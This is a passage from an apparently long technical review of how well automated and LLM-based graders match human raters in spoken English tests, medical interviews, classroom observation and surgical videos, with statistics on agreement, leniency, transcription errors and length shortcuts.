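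Uehara also compared the five measurements with the other criteria in the archive. Their average had a correlation of 0.686 with human scores for logicality, although none of them measures logic, because fluent speakers tended to get higher marks for everything. Once Uehara held the overall score constant, the correlation was 0.44 for fluency but −0.17 for logicality and −0.30 for sophistication. A vendor could quote the 0.686 as evidence that its software assesses reasoning, so anyone validating scores for separate criteria should also ask for correlations with the overall score held constant.

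### Speech language models as graders

Speech LLMs not trained on human scores have so far been poor at scoring delivery. When Parikh and colleagues used Qwen2-Audio to score read-aloud sentences, its fluency scores had a correlation of only 0.053 with experts' scores, close to chance. Yet 89.5% of the model's fluency scores were within two points of the experts' on the 0–10 scale, because both sets of scores were mostly fairly high. The model gave an average of 7.59 to sentences that experts had scored 7 or above for fluency, and 7.55 to the rest.

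Training on human scores makes a large difference. In *Rubric-Guided Fine-tuning of SpeechLLMs* (2026), the same group trained Qwen2-Audio on half of the sentences and tested it on the other half. The best version learned from all five raters' separate scores and predicted both a score and its uncertainty.

The table compares these results with tests of other models on open answers.

| Model | Task | Trained on | Fluency | Accuracy | Prosody |
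|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Reading aloud | No scored speech | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Reading aloud | 2,500 sentences with human scores | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Open answers | No scored speech | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Open answers | No scored speech | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| VoxPA | Open answers | Human scores for reading aloud, then Gemini 2.0's scores for open answers | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

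All the figures are correlations with human scores, but accuracy means pronunciation in the read-aloud task, while in the open task it also includes grammar and vocabulary.

After training, Qwen2-Audio agreed with individual raters about as well as they agreed with one another. For fluency, its average QWK with a single rater was 0.52, compared with 0.50 between two raters. For accuracy, it was slightly lower, at 0.51 compared with 0.56. However, the same five people supplied both the training and reference scores, so the model may have learned some of their scoring habits. It also rarely or never gave scores at the ends of the scale. A practice tool with this fault could give very weak readers reasonably good scores.

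The open answers come from *OpenEnded* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of recordings of Mandarin speakers practising English with a chatbot. Three annotators scored 1,000 answers from 1 to 5 and discussed any scores that differed by two points or more. Gemini 2.5 was no better overall at scoring them than Gemini 2.0, despite being the stronger general model. The researchers examined Gemini 2.0's scores more closely and found many 3s and hardly any 1s or 5s. Both models are now old, so newer ones may do better, but the study shows that a model's general ability does not reliably predict how well it will score speech.

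VoxPA, a smaller model built for the task, was trained on about 6,100 answers scored by the LLM Gemini 2.0, yet it agreed with human raters more closely than Gemini did. Some of Gemini's errors were probably random, and these tend to average out over thousands of examples. If Gemini had consistently favoured certain speakers, VoxPA would probably have learned to do the same. Training on LLM scores can therefore save money, but researchers still need human scores for the final test.

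On Speak & Improve, larger models have brought little benefit. Phan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.829 between their grader's scores and human scores, with 84.7% of its overall scores within half a point. Two rival systems with quite different designs reached 0.827 and 0.826. Doubling the size of the LLM did not reduce the error. Random error in the human scores may be one limit on agreement.

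Phan and colleagues also trained the same design ten times, and its RMSE ranged from 0.357 to 0.377. The rival systems' RMSEs, 0.360 and 0.364, fall within that range. Chance in a single training run may therefore determine which of the three comes first, so a buyer has little reason to choose between them on accuracy.

### Commercial speaking apps

Learners mostly encounter automated scoring in apps whose scoring methods are not public. Chen and Sun tested three popular Chinese apps on 30 first-year students at Suzhou City University, using questions adapted from IELTS. Three experienced teachers scored the same recordings out of 100.

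| Scorer | Average score | Standard deviation | Correlation with teachers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' average | 86.4 | 3.3 | – |
| AI Speaking Master | 86.6 | 3.0 | 0.854 |
| TalkAI Language Practice | 86.2 | 3.4 | 0.873 |
| SmartSpeech AI Assessment | 92.0 | 2.9 | 0.869 |

The correlations are high for such a narrow range of scores. SmartSpeech ranked the students about as well as the other two apps, but its scores were 5.6 points higher than the teachers' on average. The study's figures imply limits of agreement of about 2.6 to 8.6 points above the teachers' scores. Subtracting 5.6 from every SmartSpeech score would therefore bring most of them within three points of the teachers', but the correction would need to be tested on other students.

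Chen and Sun's data can't support their view that TalkAI is the most promising of the three apps for high-stakes tests. With 30 students, the confidence interval for TalkAI's correlation runs from 0.747 to 0.938, and the differences between the apps were not significant. The students all came from a course that one of the researchers taught, and they were similar in ability, so the study can't show how the apps would score a beginner or a near-native speaker.

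Other systems whose methods are secret agree much less well with human raters. *Impact of automated scoring on interpreting performance and self-regulated learning* compares Yunyi, which scores interpreting (spoken translation), with two trained raters on 40 recordings. Yunyi's average score was 53, while the raters' was 80, and the correlation between total scores was only 0.36. Yunyi agreed well with the raters on logical coherence (0.79), but hardly at all on whether the interpreter had conveyed the original information (0.12). Since conveying that information is an interpreter's central task, students who used Yunyi's scores to guide their practice would get little reliable help with it.

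## How closely machines match expert raters of clinical and teaching performances

Machine scores generally match expert ratings less closely for clinical interviews and lessons than for spoken English. Experts also agree less with one another on these performances, which makes it harder to tell how much of the gap between machine and expert scores is machine error.

### Spoken interviews with a virtual patient

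At Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing, 92 fourth-year medical students each interviewed a virtual patient aloud for up to 15 minutes. An LLM with a synthetic voice played the patient, who had a fever, diarrhoea or a cough. Speech recognition turned the students' words into text, and another LLM, DeepSeek-V3, scored the interviews. DeepSeek-V3 takes only text, so it had no access to tone of voice.

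*Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring in a Voice-Based Virtual Standardized Patient* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared automated scores with those of ten faculty members. The rubric gave 50 points for information gathering, based on about 40 checklist items, and 50 for communication, based on ten criteria such as summarising and humane care. Each student had one faculty rater, who supervised the interview and did not see the AI's score. The raters had a brief orientation but no formal calibration.

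| Score | ICC | Rank correlation | Average difference (human minus AI) | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total (0–100) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.26 | −4.95 to 7.48 |
| Information gathering (0–50) | 0.54 | 0.49 | −0.38 | −5.52 to 4.77 |
| Communication (0–50) | 0.29 | 0.28 | 1.29 | −1.69 to 4.28 |

The limits for the total score are wide relative to the spread of students' scores. The faculty gave half of the students between 91 and 95 out of 100, so a seven-point difference could move a student from near the bottom of the group to near the top. The true limits are probably even wider, because the reported ones seem to leave out differences in severity between raters. The standard deviations of the two sets of scores suggest a range of about −6.5 to 9.

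Differences between faculty raters accounted for 37% of the variation in faculty scores that remained after allowing for the AI's score and the patient's illness. One rater gave a median of 87 to students whose AI median was 91, while another gave a median of 92 to students whose AI median was 89.

No student had two faculty raters, so the study can't show whether a second faculty member would have agreed with the first any better than the AI did. The narrow range of scores also lowers the ICC, which Gao and colleagues estimate would be about 0.72 in a group with a wider range of ability.

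Their figures suggest that the AI gave relatively low scores to weak students, although they write that it gave them relatively high ones. They plotted the human score minus the AI score against the average of the two, and the slope was −0.55, so the human score rises relative to the AI score as a student's average falls. The faculty score would be about four points higher than the AI's for a student five points below the middle of the group, and about 1.5 points lower for a student five points above it.

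The spread of the scores supports this reading. The AI's totals ranged from 77 to 100 (standard deviation 4.6), and the faculty's from 84 to 99 (standard deviation 3.4). Most of the effect comes from communication, where the slope was −0.94. For information gathering, the slope was only −0.10, which could be due to chance.

The researchers' statement could still hold for students whom the faculty scored low, because some of them had a harsh rater and the AI would tend to place them nearer the average. But a school that uses the AI to find struggling students would start from the AI's scores. A student ten points below another on the AI's scale was only 3.7 points lower on the faculty's, so many of the students the AI flagged would not look weak to the faculty.

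### Transcripts of junior doctors' interviews

In the Peking Union study, the faculty had evidence that the AI lacked. The Japanese study described earlier, *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators*, gave the models and educators the same transcripts and found even lower ICCs with the educators' consensus: 0.04 for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 0.22 for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Twenty junior doctors each completed a station on abdominal pain and one on chest pain. Half of the 40 transcripts came from typed chats with a simulated patient. Each model scored each transcript once, rating six criteria from 1 to 6, without seeing any marked examples.

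The two models differed in ways that the low ICCs don't show. Gemini's scores had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the consensus, and it put 69% of transcript pairs in the same order as the educators did. Its main fault was scoring too low, by 1.09 points on average. Before the two educators discussed their scores, they differed by about as much, with one averaging 1.12 points higher than the other, and they never gave exactly the same overall score. Adding about a point to Gemini's scores might remove much of its disagreement with the consensus, but that would need testing on new transcripts.

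More seriously, GPT-5.2 ordered only 49% of pairs as the educators did, and its rank correlation was 0.31, partly because it gave nearly everyone similar scores. Its averages for the 20 doctors varied less than half as much as the educators' did.

The largest gap was on management, the plan for tests and treatment, where GPT-5.2 averaged 2.93 and the educators averaged 5.20. On the rubric, a 3 means the plan is appropriate but lacks specificity. The researchers suggest that the educators accepted a brief plan from a junior doctor who would work under supervision, while the models marked down plans that left out details. This is a guess, because the researchers did not collect the models' explanations for their scores. Adding a few marked transcripts to the prompt would be an easy way to test it.

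### LLMs and surgeons as oral examiners

Surgeons in the United States take an oral examination for certification. In *Large Language Models as Examinees and Graders in Simulated General Surgery Oral*, Huang, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) simulated this examination in text, with six LLMs as the candidates. The three cases were a hernia, a blocked bowel and suspected appendicitis. The same LLMs and three senior surgeons then scored every answer from 0 to 3.

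This crossed design produced 162 scores, and the researchers could divide the variation among them by source. The last column corrects for the variation each source would show by chance.

| Source | What it means | Share of variation | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinee | Some examinees did better overall | 10.7% | 9.0% |
| Grader | Some graders were harsher overall | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| Case | Some cases were harder | 0.1% | 0% |
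| Examinee and grader | Graders ranked the examinees differently | 36.0% | 23.0% |
| Examinee and case | Examinees did better on different cases | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Grader and case | Graders were harsher on different cases | 15.6% | 10.4% |
| Remainder | Everything else, including random error | 26.0% | – |

Graders' disagreement about which examinees were better accounted for far more of the variation in scores than differences in graders' overall severity did, and for more than real differences between examinees. Correcting each grader's average would therefore have helped little. Real differences between examinees would probably account for a larger share in a real examination, because the six LLMs examined here performed at similar levels (averages of 2.30 to 2.89) and human candidates vary more.

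Consistency across graders (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.697 for the LLMs and −0.923 for the surgeons. A negative value means the surgeons tended to rank the examinees in opposing orders, which can easily happen by chance with three raters and six examinees. The LLM panel was also twice as large, and by the Spearman–Brown formula, three of these LLMs would reach only about 0.53. Huang and colleagues estimate that eight LLM graders would reach 0.80, but the same formula gives 11.

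The surgeons had no calibration training, so Huang and colleagues do not conclude that LLMs are better examiners. Five of the six LLMs also scored their own answers higher than the other LLMs scored them, although this difference could be due to chance.

The study's pass/fail results contain an error. Huang and colleagues say they counted a score of 2 or 3 as a pass, and only 14 of the 162 scores were below 2. At most 14 of the 18 answers could therefore have received both passes and fails, but they report 17. They probably counted only a 3 as a pass, so the reported disagreement is too high for the stated pass mark.

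### EduPanel and teaching videos

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested an AI system on 12 teaching videos about topics such as cell division and Kepler's third law. The system uses Gemini 3 Flash in three roles. The first lists the video's content and possible mistakes. The second uses that list to score factual accuracy and topic coverage. The third scores the video on the other eight criteria from the viewpoint of a specified learner, such as a 12-year-old who doesn't know the word "chromosome".

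Twelve experts with teaching experience scored the same videos from 1 to 5 on the ten criteria before seeing the AI's scores. The researchers had started with 24 criteria and left out some on which the AI gave almost every good video top marks. The study therefore provides little evidence about criteria on which the AI can't tell good videos apart.

EduPanel's scores had a mean absolute error of 0.85 against the experts' consensus (their average without the highest and lowest scores). The experts' own errors ranged from 0.58 to 1.00, with a median of 0.87. The comparison slightly favours the experts because their own scores helped form the consensus.

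Matching the median expert was an undemanding test because the experts disagreed so much. Their Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.38. Judging from the spread of their scores, a program that gave every video the same middling score on every criterion would have an error of about 0.7. EduPanel's error of 0.85 is therefore little evidence that it can tell a good video from a poor one.

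EduPanel matched a second set of reference scores much more closely. One researcher set these after reading the experts' scores, their discussion and Gemini's commentary. EduPanel's error fell to 0.55, and its correlation with these scores was 0.84. But a version of EduPanel that used a GPT model had a larger error against the second set (1.00) than against the experts' consensus (0.87). This may be because Gemini's commentary moved the reference scores towards Gemini's own.

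Some of that influence may have been justified. In a video on meiosis, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase. EduPanel flagged the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. The study can't show how often the commentary corrected the experts and how often it misled the researcher.

EduPanel's results on visual criteria also depend on this second reference. EduPanel overrated videos by 0.67 points on the three criteria that require seeing the video (factual accuracy, visual explanation and visual design) and by 0.24 on the others. The GPT version showed almost no overall bias on the visual criteria, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, and it overrated factual accuracy by 0.66.

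When EduPanel had only a transcript, its error rose from 0.55 to 1.07, its correlation with the reference fell from 0.84 to 0.23, and it underrated the visual criteria by 0.45. These figures may exaggerate the loss because the reference drew on commentary from the full system.

Dong and colleagues then tested whether experts would notice bad AI scores. They showed the experts the AI's scores and reasons, but replaced 34 of the 120 scores with ones at least two points away from the original. The experts, who knew only that the AI could be wrong, rated how far they agreed with each score. The researchers excluded eight of the planted errors because the experts had no clear consensus or the video alone was not enough to reveal the error, which left 26 for analysis. A planted error got a lower agreement rating than a correct score about 77% of the time (an AUC of 0.77, where guessing would give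 0.5).

The experts clearly disagreed with only 44% of the planted errors, and also with 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They revised 21% of their own scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. All of them had scored the videos themselves before seeing the AI's scores. Reviewers who see the AI's score first might catch fewer errors.

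### Classroom observation

Trained observers often score lessons with the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS), which rates criteria such as warmth, use of time and quality of feedback from 1 to 7. Early attempts to automate this with LLMs did badly. *Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs* (2023) mentions correlations of −0.05 to 0.07 with experts' scores on one criterion, instructional dialogue.

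In *I Code or AI Code*, Fong, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to score transcripts of 71 recordings from Hong Kong kindergartens, each 15 to 20 minutes long. People made the transcripts, so speech recognition errors did not affect the model's scores. Two of eight trained raters watched each recording, and their scores were averaged. The researchers had prepared GPT-5 with 16 other transcripts and the human scores and notes for them.

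The weighted kappa across all ten criteria was 0.681, which Fong and colleagues describe as a reliable standard for CLASS. Within individual criteria, however, the correlations ranged from 0.03 for productivity to 0.44 for positive climate.

The pooled figure is high because some criteria nearly always get high scores and others low ones. The raters averaged 7.0 for the absence of a negative climate and 2.4 for concept development, and GPT-5 averaged 5.9 and 2.8. A program that gave every classroom the same ten scores (GPT-5's averages, rounded to whole numbers) could not distinguish one classroom from another, but the study's averages and standard deviations imply that the program's pooled quadratic-weighted kappa would be about 0.65. Validation studies should therefore calculate agreement separately for each criterion.

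The recordings were also easier than most. The researchers chose ones with clear speech and preferred classrooms with a single teacher, which excluded 83% of the videos.

Models trained on human scores have done better. In *Multimodal Assessment of Classroom Discourse Quality*, Hou, Bühler and colleagues (2025) used 92 German mathematics lessons, cut into 367 segments of about 16 minutes. Two of 14 trained raters scored each lesson from 1 to 4 on three criteria. The researchers trained the model on the transcript, the sound and one video frame per second, and tested it on teachers who were not in the training data.

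The table gives the QWK between two raters and between the model and the raters' average. These aren't directly comparable, so the "Third rater" column shows how well another rater would agree with the average, estimated with the formula for the human-like ceiling.

| Criterion | Two raters | Third rater (estimate) | Text | Sound | Video | Text and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of discourse (how much students contribute) | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
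| Questioning | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Explanations | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

With text and sound, the model was about as good as another rater would be. The raw comparison of 0.38 with 0.33 does not show that it was clearly better. Sound helped most with the nature of discourse, probably because it shows how many people speak and for how long. Adding video lowered the average slightly, to 0.36, but all three criteria are about talk, so video might still help in scoring other aspects of lessons.

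Much the same team extended the work to 18 criteria in *Validating automated assessments of teaching effectiveness using multimodal data* (Fütterer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), and reported that machine scores were more accurate than human ones on 11. Rivedal, in *New research reveals whether AI can judge teaching as well as people*, an article from a co-author's university, writes that the 11 included discourse, clarity and eliciting students' thinking. Two trained reviewers found the machine scores slightly more plausible on average, but preferred the human scores for classroom routines and the handling of disruptions. The reference scores came from human raters, so "more accurate" means closer to those raters' judgements.

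A different test is whether scores identify the teachers whose pupils learn most. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 LLMs score transcripts of American primary school mathematics lessons. They compared these scores with those of experts who had watched videos of the lessons, and with estimates of how much more each teacher's pupils gained in a year than their earlier results predicted.

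The LLMs agreed more with one another than with the experts. Models that agreed more with the experts did not match pupils' learning gains correspondingly better, and in many cases matched them worse. Combining several models weakened the match further. A panel of LLMs therefore cannot replace a panel of independent raters. A weak relation with yearly gains is less surprising, because even a perfect rater could not predict a year's learning well from a transcript of part of one lesson.

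*Measuring Teaching with LLMs* (2025) suggests that training on human ratings can also go on too long. Its models first learned general features of teaching that matched student outcomes well, but longer training may have led them to fit the noise in individual ratings.

### Surgical skill from video

Surgical examiners commonly assess technical skill with the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), which covers aspects such as respect for tissue and economy of movement. *X-AQA* (2026) uses a multimodal LLM to score eight OSATS criteria in videos of people stitching a practice pad, with the median of three raters' scores as the reference. The researchers cut each recording into clips of up to 32 seconds and gave every clip the scores of the whole recording. If a trainee gets a low score for handling the material roughly once, most of the clips given that score will show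 careful work. Scoring each clip separately would produce better training data but take raters much longer.

*SurgSkill-Bench* (2026), a pilot collection of surgical training videos with OSATS scores, has two tests. In the first, the model receives only the video, so the test shows whether it can judge the surgery itself. The second can't show this because the model also receives the expert's written comments, which can nearly give away the score (for example, "rough with the tissue").

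Surgical robots record the exact movements of the instruments, which can give an automated scorer evidence that an examiner lacks. *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery* (2026) describes an earlier neural network that predicted OSATS scores from such data, and aims to predict them while the surgeon is still working. Movement data suit criteria such as economy of movement, but they don't directly show what happened to the tissue.

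Most of these models learn to score with one rubric and can't apply another. *Toward Cross-Rubric Surgical Skill Assessment via Joint Embedding Prediction* (2026) tries to address this limitation by describing the criteria in words, and notes that prompting general models to score surgery remains difficult.

For some procedures, the human scores may be too poor to serve as a reference. *RAUL* (2026) studies ureteroscopy, in which a surgeon passes a thin camera through the urinary tract. It cites earlier findings that people reviewing videos of the procedure did not reliably distinguish expert surgeons from less skilled ones, and that scores from crowds of reviewers correlated poorly with experts' scores. High agreement with such ratings would be weak evidence that an automated score measures surgical skill.

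### Checklist facts and judgements of manner

Machines seem to match experts better on facts that a checklist can record than on judgements of manner. At Peking Union, the ICC was 0.54 for information gathering and 0.29 for communication. Anyone with an accurate transcript can check whether a student asked when the fever started, but whether the student showed humane care is a matter of judgement, and much of the evidence is in the student's voice.

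Part of that gap comes from the faculty scores. Differences between raters accounted for 23% of the unexplained variation in information gathering but 52% in communication. The faculty also gave nearly everyone a high communication score, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points out of 50, which left little variation for the AI to match.

The pattern also has exceptions. In the Hong Kong kindergartens, GPT-5 agreed best with raters on positive climate, which is largely about warmth, and worst on productivity, which sounds more factual. Teachers often put warmth into words, but a transcript shows much less about whether children are waiting around or moving smoothly to the next activity.

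Test designers can replace a judgement of manner, such as "shows humane care", with a checklist item, such as "acknowledges the patient's fear in words". This would probably raise agreement, but a student who recites "that must be frightening" while looking at the clock would get full marks.

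## Finding where machine and human scores diverge, and why

Two machines with the same overall agreement with human raters can fail in different ways. One may undermark people who speak fast, while the other gives nearly everyone a middling score. Researchers have to look at individual performances to tell such faults apart, find what the large disagreements have in common, and work out which score was wrong.

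### Mapping the gaps

The gap is the machine score minus the human score, so a positive gap means the machine gave the higher score. Researchers should calculate it for every performance on every criterion, using the original ratings rather than adjudicated marks. They can then plot the gaps twice, once against the human score and once against the machine score. The two plots often look quite different, and comparing them helps to identify central tendency.

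The next step is to average the gaps by criterion, task and rater. Suppose three examiners each marked a random third of the recordings, and the machine scored 0.3 points above them on average. If the gap is about 0.3 for all three, the machine is probably lenient. If the gaps are 0.0, 0.1 and 0.8, the third examiner is probably severe, and lowering the machine's scores would be a mistake. Large gaps only on criteria such as palpation suggest that the machine lacked visual evidence.

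Ten criteria, four tasks and six raters make 240 combinations, and some will have large average gaps between machine and human scores by chance. It is safer to look for patterns in half of the recordings and check them in the other half.

A regression then relates the gap to properties of the recording:

gap = b₀ + b₁ × (speaking time) + b₂ × (speech rate) + b₃ × (recording quality) + terms for criterion, task and rater

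Recording quality can be measured as the ratio of speech to background noise. If b₁, the coefficient for speaking time, is 0.01 points per second, the machine score minus the human score is 0.2 points higher for someone who speaks for 40 seconds than for someone who speaks for 20 seconds at the same rate. The human score should not be a predictor, because any error in it also affects this difference, so the two would be related even if the machine were perfect.

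The coefficients don't establish causes, because people who record in noisy rooms may differ from other candidates in many ways. To test whether noise itself lowers scores, researchers can add noise to clear recordings and have the machine score them again.

### Re-marking the largest gaps blind

Experts should then re-mark the recordings with the largest gaps in both directions, without seeing either score. Including some recordings with small gaps keeps the experts from assuming every original score was wrong. Each recording needs two or three experts, because a single new rating is as likely to be wrong as the original human score.

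Suppose an examiner gave a recording 2 and the machine gave it 4. Three experts give it 4, 4 and 3, an average of 3.67. This is 1.67 points above the examiner's score, and the examiner and machine differ by 2 points, so about 83% of the gap looks like examiner error. If the experts had given it 2, 2 and 3, the figure would be 17%, and most of the gap would look like machine error. The estimate is rough for one recording but more dependable as an average over many.

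Experts will often prefer the machine's score to the examiner's, because selecting the answers with the largest gaps also selects the examiners' worst mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 answers with a rater reliability of 0.60, the variance of the examiners' errors was 0.26 and that of the machine's was 0.10. On average, examiner error would account for 0.26 ÷ 0.36, or 72%, of each gap. That result would show that the machine makes smaller errors than a single examiner, but its errors could still fall mostly on one kind of candidate. Experts who share the examiners' biases will also repeat them.

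Christodoulou (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, reports that most of the big disagreements between human and AI judges of children's writing came from human mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. Her company, No More Marking, sells AI judging, and she describes a qualitative review, not blind re-marking. Similar mistakes could plausibly happen in speech tests too, for example when an examiner enters a score for the wrong candidate. A log of who entered each score, and when, can help find them.

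Once the experts have confirmed a machine error, someone should listen to the recording while reading the machine's transcript. Four causes are common enough to check each time.

### Transcription errors

A speech recogniser identifies words using both the sound and which words usually go together. When an accent, fast speech or a poor microphone makes the sound unclear, it relies more on the usual word patterns. It may then replace the name of a drug with a more common word, and a student who named the right treatment loses credit for it.

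A speech recogniser can raise a grammar score by correcting some of a learner's errors in the transcript. If a learner says "yesterday he go to market", the transcript may read "yesterday he goes to the market". *LearnerVoice* (2024), which describes 50 hours of speech by Korean learners of English, notes that recognisers often correct grammatical errors. Michot and colleagues (2024), in *Error-preserving Automatic Speech Recognition of Young English Learners' Language*, attribute this to the powerful language model inside most recognisers. They trained a recogniser on about 85 hours of English spoken by Swiss schoolchildren, and it preserved many more of the children's errors than other models did.

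The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. An average error rate can hide poor recognition of the people whose speech matters most. Kellert, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate WER*, tested six systems on online Spanish lessons. The best had an error rate of 15.6% overall, but 22.9% for learners and 12.8% for instructors. Whisper's error rates were 50.9% for learners and 28.2% for instructors. Training another model on about 16 hours of corrected transcripts from similar lessons cut its error rate for learners from 38.8% to 24.0%.

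The word error rate also counts every word equally. Husain, Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Beyond WER*, tested recognisers on conversational English from India, Indonesia and Latin America. Whisper's error rate was between 10% and 16%, yet it transcribed only 2–7% of fillers such as "um" and missed more than a fifth of names. If a candidate says 90 words and eight "ums", a recogniser that drops every "um" but gets the rest right has an error rate of 8%. A grader that measures pauses from the timing of words would treat the missing fillers as silence, and a grader that counts fillers would find none.

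Newer recognisers need not have this fault. Husain and colleagues, who work for the language-learning company Stimuler, found that Qwen3-Omni, a larger model, kept 83–93% of the fillers without special training. The exact figures are uncertain because the reference transcripts came mostly from another AI model, with human checks on 750 utterances.

Recognition errors can also vary with the trait a test measures. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of speech and thought disorder, the recogniser's error rate rose with clinicians' ratings of severity. If weak speakers of English similarly get worse transcripts, recognition errors lower some scores more than others and don't cancel out over a large group. They may also make the machine look better at identifying weak speakers than it would be with accurate transcripts.

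To confirm that transcription is the cause, researchers can have people transcribe perhaps 100 recordings word for word, including slips and fillers, and give those transcripts to the same grader. If the gaps between machine and human scores shrink, the recogniser was at fault. Misheard words usually push machine scores below human scores for content or vocabulary, while grammar that the recogniser has corrected usually pushes them above human scores for grammar, mainly for weaker speakers. *Beyond ASR Transcription Accuracy* (Koizumi, 2026) similarly compared Whisper and human transcripts for 107 Japanese learners, to test whether Whisper's could be used to analyse proficiency. A new recogniser needs testing at every proficiency level. Phan and colleagues tried one in their CASA grader that reduced errors for A2 speakers but increased them for C1 speakers.

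### Length and fluency in place of quality

In a 2002 study designed to trick an automated essay scorer, the most effective essay repeated the same paragraphs 37 times. It got the highest possible score from the machine and the lowest from a human reader. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, point out that a speaker could try the same trick by talking for longer. Better speakers usually say more, so a model trained on human scores learns to reward length.

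They compared human scores with those of three graders on 300 submissions to Speak & Improve. The table shows rank correlations.

| Source of scores | With human scores | With number of words | With speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | – | 0.659 | 0.450 |
| ModernBERT, trained on transcripts | 0.758 | 0.872 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM with no training on scored answers | 0.755 | 0.733 | – |
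| wav2vec 2.0, trained on audio | 0.612 | 0.780 | 0.705 |

The two trained graders' scores follow length more closely than human scores do, and Gao, Gales and Knill conclude that the graders rely too much on it. But this would happen even if the graders gave length the right weight. Human scores, unlike the graders', contain rater errors and judgements about things the graders can't detect, and both weaken the correlation between human scores and word count.

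If a grader makes the best possible predictions of human scores from a transcript, its scores' correlation with word count should equal the human scores' correlation with word count divided by the correlation between the grader's scores and the human scores. For ModernBERT, that is 0.659 ÷ 0.758, or 0.87, almost exactly the observed value. For wav2vec 2.0 and speaking time, it is 0.450 ÷ 0.612, or 0.74, slightly above the observed 0.705. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, but these results suggest that neither grader overvalued length among these speakers. Regressing the gap between machine and human scores on length is a better check. If the grader gives length the right weight, the gap should be unrelated to length, as long as nobody has stretched the machine scores to match the spread of the human scores.

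A grader can pass this check and still reward padding, because the speakers in the data were probably not padding their answers. Researchers can test this directly by repeating the candidate's first 20 seconds at the end of each answer and scoring it again. An examiner would give no credit for the repetition, so any rise in the machine score shows how much a candidate could gain from it. Researchers can similarly test whether the score depends on content by submitting fluent answers to the wrong question.

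Gao, Gales and Knill also changed how the graders learn. Their training rewards agreement with human scores and subtracts a penalty for correlation with length:

quantity to maximise = correlation with human scores − λ × correlation with length

A larger λ means a stronger penalty. At a λ of about 0.13, ModernBERT's correlation with word count fell to the human level, and its agreement with human scores remained competitive. wav2vec 2.0's correlation with speaking time reached the human level at a λ of about 0.17, with a larger loss of agreement. With stronger penalties, agreement fell more sharply in both graders. Some loss of accuracy might be acceptable in a high-stakes test to discourage padding, but the experiment measured only correlations, so the repeated-speech test would still be needed.

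Evidence from essays more clearly suggests that AI markers use surface features as a proxy for quality. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (2026), the report of a project led from the University of Cambridge, compared LLMs with human markers on psychology essays. The AI marks rose slightly with essay length, sentence complexity, linking words and especially range of vocabulary, while the human marks had almost no relation to any of these. Random error in the human marks can't explain this difference, because correcting for it leaves a near-zero correlation near zero.

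### Leniency

A lenient machine scores above human raters by about the same amount at every level, so plotting the gap against score level gives a roughly flat line above zero. Parikh and colleagues suspected that training LLMs to be helpful and polite makes them less likely to mark harshly. How lenient a model is also depends on how people use it.

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026), Kay, Rutherford and colleagues from Cardiff, Melbourne and Sheffield Hallam universities had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. They combined these marks into an overall mark out of 100 for each essay. The human markers' average overall mark was 66.1.

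| What the model received | GPT-4o compared with human average | GPT-5.1 compared with human average |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric, with essays marked separately | +1.2 | −3.6 |
| The rubric, with essays marked one after another in the same chat | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| The rubric and examples of human marks | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
| The rubric and examples of human marks with feedback | +5.2 | +2 to +4 |

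Marking all the essays in one chat raised GPT-5.1's average score by almost 11 points, although the essays and rubric were the same. Kay and colleagues speculate that the model's marking drifted upwards as it went along. Plotting the gaps between machine and human scores in the order of marking would show whether this happened. Subtracting a fixed number of points is a reasonable correction for leniency only if the prompt, the model and the way it receives the work stay the same.

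A machine average close to the human average can also hide opposite errors on different criteria. GPT-4o scored content up to 16.1 points above the human average and presentation up to 8 points below it. Feedback based on these scores would mislead students about what to work on, even if the overall scores looked right.

The average gap can also be positive because of central tendency. If a machine gives everyone about 6 out of 10 and most of the class deserves 4 or 5, it looks lenient. The strong students' scores distinguish central tendency from leniency, because a lenient machine would score those students too high as well.

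### Central tendency and the narrowing to expect

A machine with central tendency scores weak performances too high and strong ones too low. Plotting the gaps between machine and human scores against the human score would make even a perfect machine seem to have this fault, because some of the examiners' lowest scores are too low and some of their highest are too high.

True scores also vary less than examiners' scores do. When the examiners' scores have a reliability of 0.60, the standard deviation of true scores is 77% as large.

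A real machine's scores should vary even less, because the machine has to estimate the true scores. A model trained to minimize squared error predicts closer to the average when the evidence is weak. The best predictions have a standard deviation equal to that of the human scores multiplied by the correlation between machine and human scores. For the earlier set of 100 answers, that is 0.81 × 0.67, or 0.54. The machine's scores had a standard deviation of 0.57, so their spread was about right.

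Grouping the same answers by the machine's score instead of the examiner's makes this visible.

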